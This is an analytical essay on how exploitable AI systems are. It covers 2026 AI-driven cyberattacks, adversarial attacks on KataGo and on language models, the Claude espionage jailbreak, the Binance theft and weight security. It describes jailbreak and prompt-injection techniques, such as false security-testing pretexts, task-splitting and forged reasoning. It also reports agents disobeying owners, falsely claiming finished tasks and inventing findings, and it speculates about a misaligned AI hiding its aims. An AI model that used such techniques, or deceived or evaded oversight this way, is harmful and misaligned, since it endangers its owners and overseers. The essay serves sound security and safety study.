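
The cost of some attacks seems to have fallen sharply in 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining cheap open models or illicitly resold access with software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Security testers originally built such software to check their clients' defences. The agents worked faster than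 people, searched exhaustively and learned instantly from failed attempts.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. We would expect this from the profit calculation when searching takes less effort.

Japan has the most detailed figures. Its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of breaches by unauthorised access each month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about 10 a day to 52. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be higher. But one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, so the number of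 separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI tools but does not give a count.

The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October. The US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI said that these attacks chain together several small misconfigurations to gain administrator privileges (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Each misconfiguration may have seemed too minor to fix.

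According to the NCSC, ordinary good practice could prevent nearly every attack it had seen. This is encouraging because the remedies are already known, but many organisations hadn't applied them after decades of cybercrime. The NCSC's assessment also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. It described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier.

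Even noisy attacks took time to notice. According to 3 November reporting on the NCSC's annual review, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency said attacks had begun rising in September. That two-month delay is short compared with those in the history of webcams, but it could matter if an AI system were gathering resources at the same time.

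### Whether defences are changing

Software companies were repairing flaws at a record rate even before the attacks increased. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that large providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster.

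So AI prompted many repairs without a theft happening first. This is good for safety, but it makes criminals less important to the argument. As with Code Red, a fix still protects only those who install it. The NCSC's review found that even hackers linked to governments often used flaws that already had a fix.

Governments have also begun to respond. Britain plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Liability would address the weak incentives that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had blamed for insecure technology, but a consultation is only an early step towards a law. Britain has also allocated £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Japan's ruling party spoke of "a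 state of emergency in cyber space". The Japanese government promised a package of emergency measures.

Plans and budgets show that people have noticed the problem, but it is too early to tell whether their efforts will reduce the number of successful attacks. The rate of breaches in 2027 will be better evidence of that.

Defenders may find it harder than attackers to benefit from AI. David Chismon of the NCSC said that an attacker's software can detect when a break-in has worked, while a defender's often can't detect whether an action made anyone safer. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can shut down the defender's company. Chismon therefore concludes, in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it. The NCSC is more optimistic about the long run in its annual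 review, because defenders control their own networks and can change them.

The pressure to respond quickly could also lead people to give AI systems more power. The FBI wants organisations to revoke stolen passwords and isolate compromised systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This doesn't necessarily require AI, but Britain has committed £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country. An agent that can cut a hospital's computers off from its network would be dangerous if someone hijacked it or if it turned out to be misaligned.

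In the earlier model, this response would lower the chance that some attacks succeed but raise d, the chance that people give an AI system dangerous power. Crime committed with AI may persuade people that they need AI to defend themselves, especially if human defenders are too slow, so the argument that crime makes people more cautious about AI is incomplete.

### Adapting on purpose

Some researchers think society should plan such repairs instead of waiting for losses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. The paper recommends using adaptation alongside restrictions on AI models, because restrictions get harder to enforce as more people can build or modify the models. As an example, it cites GPT-3, an early language model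 that took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some of the attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by restricting access to secret documents. It can also reduce the damage from a theft by keeping false documents on its servers alongside the real ones.

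For attacks on critical infrastructure, they suggest remedies such as spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. Thieves may never give a company a reason to pay for these, because they usually have more to gain from stealing a customer database than from causing a blackout.

Bernardi and colleagues also distinguish reactive adaptation, which follows harm, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. They mention road deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, as well as because pedestrians became more careful. Crime can likewise lead to both caution and new policy. But Britain could learn from thousands of accidents over many years, none of which threatened the whole country. To prevent a catastrophe, people have to learn from smaller harms that resemble it closely enough for the lessons to apply.

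### From thieves to a misaligned AI

There is some direct evidence that defences against thieves would also hinder a misaligned AI. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside their tests during security evaluations. Martin reports in his article on Chismon that most of them got in by basic means, including exposed passwords and keys. Fixing these weaknesses would have stopped both the models and an ordinary criminal.

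CTV News notes that testers had turned off some of the usual restrictions to see what the models could do, so these incidents were not escapes by hostile AIs. But the incidents suggest that today's AI agents, like thieves, try the easiest way in first. For now, better handling of passwords would protect against both.

The lessons apply less well to other defences. Much of the protection against theft comes from the difficulty of turning stolen access into money. This difficulty would slow an AI trying to buy computing power, but it would not stop one that already controlled a power station from turning it off.

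Thieves also move on when a target takes too much effort. Suppose a power company has 20 possible weak points, each with an independent 95% chance of being secure. A thief who tries one and then moves to another company has a 5% chance of getting in. An attacker who wants this company and tries all 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Security practices that stop nearly all crime could therefore still fail against a persistent AI.

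A theft also reveals little about an AI system's goals. A company that loses money to a forged invoice may train its agent to be more suspicious of strangers, but the agent could get better at spotting forgeries without becoming more loyal to its owner. The incidents in summer 2026 may have taught people more about AI systems' goals than ordinary crime does, because the systems themselves did something nobody had asked for. According to CTV News, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter calling on the government to help pace AI development.

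However, a misaligned AI might not provide such warnings for long. A gang that needs money this month can't put off stealing, and each theft risks exposing the flaw it used. An AI that understood how people respond to small incidents could avoid causing any until it could cause a large one.

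## Whether more capable systems become harder to exploit

An AI that can hide its aims until it is ready to act might also be able to find and fix its own weaknesses. Criminals can trick, hijack and rob today's AI agents, but by the time an AI can cause a catastrophe, it may have no flaws left to exploit. If so, nobody could use such flaws to stop a hostile AI or drain its resources.

### Agents whose mistakes nobody can predict

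The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's concept of efficiency makes this reply more precise. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, calls an agent "efficient" relative to a person or group in a given domain if they can't systematically predict its errors there.

The definition covers both beliefs and plans. A superintelligent AI would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If you had a reason to expect that, the AI could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate. Similarly, you should not expect to think of a plan that serves its goals better than the one it chose.

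Arbital compares this with the share prices of large companies. The prices often turn out to be wrong, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes over a month is almost certainly mistaken. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

Exploitation usually depends on predicting a mistake. A swindler sends a forged invoice because he expects an AI agent to believe it. If an AI were efficient relative to every swindler, none of them would know a trick they could expect to work. It could still lose money through bad luck, or because the police seized its computers. It might also tolerate some theft, for example if thieves took $100 a day and stopping them cost $200 a day. But it would not let them ruin its plans if it could easily prevent this.

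The definition does not show that such an agent will ever exist, and Arbital says that no known agent chooses plans this well outside very limited domains. One reader of the page argued that a superintelligent AI would be efficient at everything. If it corrected every bias it knew about and predicted its own errors better than people could, the reader reasoned, it would already have corrected any bias that people could predict.

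The argument that more capable AI systems become harder to exploit relies on a weak assumption, that the AI always knows more about its own errors than outsiders do. A thief who has stolen a copy of its weights could try 10,000 tricks on the copy and keep the one that worked. To be safe, the AI would need to have run a similar search on itself.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the safety problem doesn't change much when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. Most arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that are smarter than people only in some ways. Such a system could be dangerous and still make predictable mistakes in other areas, which criminals could exploit.

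Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons, either of them sufficient, to expect a very powerful AI to make few exploitable mistakes. The practical ways to build one involve a lot of optimisation, and it would also have reason to improve itself. The exception would be an AI that people made by running a known method on huge amounts of computing power and then somehow prevented from changing itself or building other agents.

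Optimisation mainly removes mistakes that hurt performance in the situations a system is optimised for. It would do little about a flaw that almost never shows up in ordinary work, even if an attacker could trigger it at will.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves it where it started, with less money. Suppose an AI rents computing power from one of three data centres. It prefers Madrid to Athens because the connection is faster, Oslo to Madrid because electricity is cheaper, and Athens to Oslo because the staff ask fewer questions. It will pay $100 each time it moves to a centre it prefers. A broker can therefore move it from Athens to Madrid, then to Oslo, and back to Athens, collecting $300 each round. If the AI began with $30,000, it would have nothing left after 100 rounds.

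The AI could have used that money to get more of whatever it wants. It can see the problem by comparing its accounts before and after one round. It could then rank the three centres consistently, or refuse any trade that would take it back to where it started at a loss. Neither change would hurt its ordinary work. A flaw like this would probably not last long in an AI that kept accounts.

Casper uses "Achilles heels" to mean rare but lasting flaws in otherwise capable systems. He describes a money pump that is harder to notice. A predictor offers an agent two boxes, having put a $1 debt in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. The agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If it considers each box equally likely to hold the $3, it expects to win (3 − 1)/2 = $1 per game. But if the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every time.

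The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability q, the agent wins 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q dollars on average, so it loses money whenever q is above 75%. A thief with a copy of the agent might reach that accuracy by first watching what the copy chose. The agent could defend itself by tossing a coin to make its choice. The predictor would then be right only half the time, and the agent really would win $1 per game on average.

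Agents that reason differently have different weaknesses. Suppose a blackmailer who is honest and never wrong writes to an AI that treats its own choices as evidence about the world. He says that either the AI will pay him $100 or it has a hidden fault that will cost it far more, but not both. Paying would be evidence that there is no fault, so the AI pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent or repair one. Real blackmailers are neither honest nor always right, so this weakness wouldn't be much use to them.

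Casper thinks training could create such flaws. For example, an agent that learns by comparing its winnings with what another choice would have paid may come to reason like the agent with the boxes. He also concedes that a system may fix some flaws by learning about them, which it could do by reading his paper. His examples show that a system could be right nearly all the time and still make predictable mistakes, but they don't show that any powerful AI will. The best evidence on that comes from experiments with systems that already outperform people at some task.

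### How researchers beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computers have played it better than the best humans for about a decade. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program can then search through possible continuations before it moves.

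The researchers trained an attacking program by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. The program could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but could not read the network's weights.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

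Researchers trained a second attacker against a version of KataGo repaired with a rule about passing, using 14% as much computing as was used to train KataGo. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which made KataGo much stronger than any human. Against the version without the rule about passing, it played 50 games at each of two higher settings, winning 82% when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% at 10 million. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on a very good home computer.

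The attacker was not a good Go player, and amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. KataGo did not detect its mistake, so the expected tendency of capable systems to correct known errors did not help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

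People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. Players had little to gain by looking for them. The second attacker needed the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip, which would cost about $53,000 at an assumed price of $1 an hour. A gang might well pay that for a reliable way to steal from an AI that controls a lot of money.

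### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The program soon learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the type of neural network that KataGo uses.

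| Defence | New attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
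| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some version of the ring. People could hardly tell some versions apart and found them equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned from one version did not carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

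The nine rounds still helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The attacker from the last round did much better, but it had used 26% as much computing as the defender, while the separately trained one had used less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the repairs. They think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks.

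Go should favour defenders, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the programs train against an opponent playing to win. But KataGo is a narrow system that can't read an account of its defeats or reason about them in words. A human novice can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation, and a more general AI might be able to do the same.

### Larger language models and better defences

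Size alone does not seem to make language models harder to exploit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI, tested attacks on models of many sizes and found that larger ones were not consistently more resistant unless they had been trained to resist attacks. With such training, larger models learned from fewer examples, although the training took more computing power. Attackers did better when they used more computing power, and they gained more from additional computing power than defenders did. But the trends suggested that defenders might eventually have the advantage with much larger models. This is a long extrapolation, because the models in the study were small by current standards.

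Defences that developers add to a model have often been weaker than their first tests suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded, but those tests generally used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, typically using a program that proposed an attack, observed the result and used it to improve the next proposal. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

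One defence repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The success rate of attacks on such defences rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Training a model on known attacks did no better, and in one case attacks went from succeeding 2% of the time to 96%. Filters that screen incoming text also failed, partly because a good attack can look like ordinary office correspondence. One successful message claimed that a new company policy required staff to delete a file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block that message would also block many legitimate ones.

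The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers were studying whether anyone could break the defences, not how much it would cost, and they assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, so criminals who need to make a profit might give up sooner.

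OpenAI has since reported much better results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to invent prompt injections. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and rewarded the models defending against it when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. This resembles the nine rounds of Go training, but on a far larger scale. OpenAI used about as much computing to train GPT-Red as it used for the same stage of training one of its main models.

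OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. In one type of attack, the attacker writes text that looks like the model's own earlier reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks in one test, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public contest. GPT-5.6 did less well in tests with strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of the attacks.

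GPT-5.6 was also more capable than GPT-5.1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training against attacks. But in a separate experiment with a smaller model, robustness rose fairly steadily during this kind of training, which suggests that the training caused much of GPT-5.6's improvement.

The experience with Go is a reason to be cautious about the 4% figure. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so the test does not show how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker trained to beat it. But real attacks would be harder because of protections in the software around the model, which the test left out. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

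Their work also shows that capability helps attackers. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and in the contest scenarios it found more successful attacks than the human contestants. It also posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents.

Results for Anthropic's models are mixed too. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. But on safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between two existing models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which suggests that newer models are not always more robust.

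Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

Tests of single attacks can miss problems that arise when an agent deals with many people over a longer time. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer, and let 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and damaged their own systems, and some reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. The paper presents 11 case studies and does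 not measure how often such failures happen. The failures involved confusion about whom to obey as well as hidden instructions, and training an agent to resist prompt injection might not fix that confusion.

### Why a low rate may not be low enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker has an even chance of success after 17 attempts if p is 4%, and after about 6,900 if p is one in 10,000. Making 6,900 attempts might still take little effort if a program writes the messages. At the lower rate, an attacker who sends one message to each of a million agents can expect to hijack about 100.

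Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an Anthropic model from late 2025. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. The table compares these figures with two simple statistical models. In one, every attempt on every target has a 4.7% chance of succeeding. In the other, 63% of targets are vulnerable, each attempt on them has a 7.5% chance of succeeding, and the rest are immune.

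| Attempts | Measured | Same chance for every target | Some targets immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The second model fits very well, but so would other mixtures of easy and hard targets, and the targets it treats as immune might give way after 10,000 attempts. If the model is right, an attacker who keeps failing may have chosen a hard target and would do better to try another. That would help a well-protected power company, but it could mean more attacks on less protected targets.

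Jailbreaks also succeed more often when the attacker persists. VentureBeat reports that in the security company Promptfoo's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation over several turns.

Repeated attempts are less useful if the owner notices them. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the owner, who then blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2), or about 17%. If the chance per attempt falls to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 0.5%. Without alerts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually in both cases. A hostile AI that watched for tricks would have the same advantage as an alert owner.

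Developers can also limit what a successful trick achieves. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test in which an automated attacker adapts to each defence, found that the most robust defences restricted where each input to a tool could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if an owner asks an agent to pay the rent, the software could require the account number to come from her saved contacts. A hidden instruction in an email might still fool the model, but the software would block the payment to the thief's account. The drawback is that the agent couldn't pay a new plumber whose details arrived by email without the owner's approval.

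A hostile AI could put similar restrictions on its own copies, which would make them harder to exploit without improving the model's judgment. Like the owner, it would then have to give up some useful actions or find a trustworthy way to approve them.

### Before transformative AI, after it, or never

FAR.AI considers what would follow if people solved adversarial robustness before transformative AI, after it, or never. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. FAR.AI's main concern is whether developers can align such systems, but the three cases also matter for criminals' ability to exploit them.

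If people make AI systems robust before the systems become powerful enough to be dangerous, criminals could not easily hijack them, but nobody could use their flaws to stop them either. FAR.AI thinks this is the best case overall, because robust systems would also be easier to align.

If researchers learn how to prevent exploitation only after very powerful systems are built, the first of those systems will still be exploitable. Criminals are most likely to hinder a hostile AI in this case, but they might also hijack a dangerous system. FAR.AI compares this period to a childhood in which developers must protect the systems from outsiders, for example by training them on computers with no internet connection. Better AI would then help researchers find a solution, and powerful systems that escaped after that would be much harder to stop.

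If nobody ever finds a way to make AI systems hard to exploit, attackers and defenders may keep improving at about the same rate. FAR.AI points out that intelligence has not made people immune to manipulation. Humans evolved among others who tried to deceive them, yet some cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom and even their lives. Without a solution, a hostile AI might always have flaws, but so would the systems people relied on to defend themselves, and AI systems might exploit one another.

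FAR.AI gave its estimates in 2023. The results for GPT-5.6 are a reason to be somewhat more optimistic about an early solution, but AI has also become much more capable since 2023, which leaves less time to find one.

### The comparison with cryptography

FAR.AI's main historical reason for hope is cryptography, where defenders seemed to have won after a long struggle. For centuries, people kept breaking each other's codes. In the Second World War, both Germany and the Allies read many of the other side's messages. The US government's Data Encryption Standard, which dates from 1975, was no longer safe by the late 1990s. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001, and experts still considered it secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote.

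Cryptographers had an advantage that AI developers lack. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try while adding very little work for users. The older standard, DES, had 56-bit keys, which allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. A machine that tested 100 billion keys a second could try them all in about eight days. Its replacement, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits, and the same machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

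Nobody has found a defense for AI models that, like a longer encryption key, adds far more to the attacker's computation than to the defender's. In the Go experiments, defenders usually used several times as much computation as the attackers who beat them. Cryptographers also know exactly what they are trying to prevent, such as someone reading a message without the key, while it is much harder to define every way a stranger might mislead an AI agent that reads email.

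Even cryptography may be less secure than it looked. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. According to the Financial Times, it does not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

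The announcement weakens the analogy in one respect. A system that has survived decades of attacks by people has proved secure against the methods they had, but a more capable attacker may be able to break it. Similarly, an AI model that resists every human swindler might still fall for a trick that another AI discovers.

But the companies' response was also an example of a mature defence. They told the US government before announcing anything. They said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. If someone finds a serious flaw in the way AI models process text, there may be no comparable replacement ready.

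A hostile AI with similar abilities could check its own encryption and fix any flaws before anyone exploited them. Its neural network would be harder to check, because nobody chose its billions of weights individually. The AI might therefore have strong encryption and still be deceived by someone who lied to it.

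## How exploitability can itself lead to catastrophe

Someone who deceives an AI system may gain the use of its skills, such as finding flaws in software, and its access, such as to a power company's network, as well as its money. An attacker can often find the same skills in another model, but only the power company's own agent has the passwords to its network.

The main objection to the argument that exploitability limits harm is that people who want to do something worse than steal can exploit the same flaws as thieves, and that thieves themselves may do more damage than they intend. In the earlier model, this objection mostly concerns h, the chance that a hijacker uses an AI system to cause a catastrophe.

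### A spying campaign run through a jailbroken model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude model to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

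Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical jobs that each looked innocent on its own, and the copies of Claude that did them lacked the context that would have revealed the overall purpose.

Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. At that ratio, one person could supervise about two dozen such attacks at once. A jailbreak can therefore supply labour that a group would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic thinks less experienced and poorer groups may now be able to attack on this scale.

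Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. They also had to use Anthropic's own service, where Anthropic eventually detected them. The company banned their accounts as it found them over the next ten days and warned the organisations affected.

The group wanted intelligence, and it passed some of the access it gained to other teams for longer-term spying. Its success is evidence that a jailbreak can turn a widely sold model into a capable attacker. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaks could lead to catastrophe, because damaging a power station or chemical plant usually takes several skills besides breaking into a computer network.

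### The Binance theft

Hackers used Binance's own AI tool to steal $6.3 billion from the company in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline based on the company's investigation. In June, an engineer on the team that looked after Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

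In September, the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, he agreed to download a coding test containing malicious software. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises payments. TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

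Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasises that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement. But he downloaded a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program that engineers use to install other software, so the same advertisement could have caught someone with no interest in AI.

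Other experts told Bloomberg that North Korean hackers may themselves be using AI models to research targets and trick employees, according to Constantin (2026) in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. Nobody has confirmed this, and the experts inferred it partly from how precise the attacks have become.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the new element was the victim's AI, and that the attackers did everything else by familiar methods that didn't require a model. His account fits the known facts best, but it leaves open how much the AI tool mattered, because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two developers without it.

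Even so, the theft illustrates the danger of a hijacked agent inside an important organisation. An intruder who takes over the agent may inherit its access to the owner's systems instead of having to break into each one. The June infection also suggests that small crimes may not prompt the right repairs, since Binance replaced the infected computer and the attackers came back through a colleague.

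By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and the company had promised to cover its customers' losses. If a hijacked AI agent opened a dam, much less of the loss would be recoverable.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can keep using the model indefinitely. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, but it could not have stopped them from using a copy on their own computers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they result from its investments in data, algorithms and computing power. It identifies 38 ways to attack them, according to Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states, and defines five levels of security.

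*Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that level 1 protects a developer only against amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers had almost finished level 2 and were working towards level 3, with a few starting on level 4. Developers don't publish this information, so the guess could easily be wrong. If it is right, a well-organised gang might be able to steal one of the best models in the world.

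A gang that stole an AI model would have to make money from it. It could demand a ransom from the developer, rent out the model or sell copies. Selling copies is attractive because the gang can sell the same weights many times, but it can't control what the buyers do with them.

There is a precedent for this in ordinary hacking. The US National Security Agency had some of the world's best hackers, but it still lost control of powerful hacking tools it had developed. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) recounts how a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tools in April 2017. Within two months, other people had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, plausibly the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

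### One flaw in many copies

Thousands of organisations may run agents based on the same model, so a trick that works on one may work on many. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The crash was an accident, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

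Suppose 20 power companies each use an AI agent, and an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to hijack any one of them. If the agents' flaws are independent, the chance that he can hijack ten or more is about one in 140,000. If the agents all have the same flaws, the chance is 10%, because an attack that works on one works on all of them. He can hijack two agents on average in both cases, so the companies might suffer the same losses over a long period. But ten simultaneous failures are more likely to cause a catastrophe than ten failures spread over several years, because neighbouring companies could not help one another.

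In practice the agents would be neither identical nor independent. Each company would give its agent different tools and surrounding software, which might stop an attack at some companies even if it fooled the model. A shared model also helps defenders if its developer runs it as an online service, because one repair can protect every customer at once. With an open-weight model, each customer has to install the repair, and many would probably be slow to do so, as they have been with other software updates.

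### An estimate of the risk from worms

Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is the most detailed attempt to quantify this kind of danger. They asked how much more damage worms would do if AI helped many more people develop what they call "elite exploits". An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a computer. An elite exploit works on more than ten million computers, doesn't require anyone to click on anything, and lets the attacker run programs with an administrator's powers.

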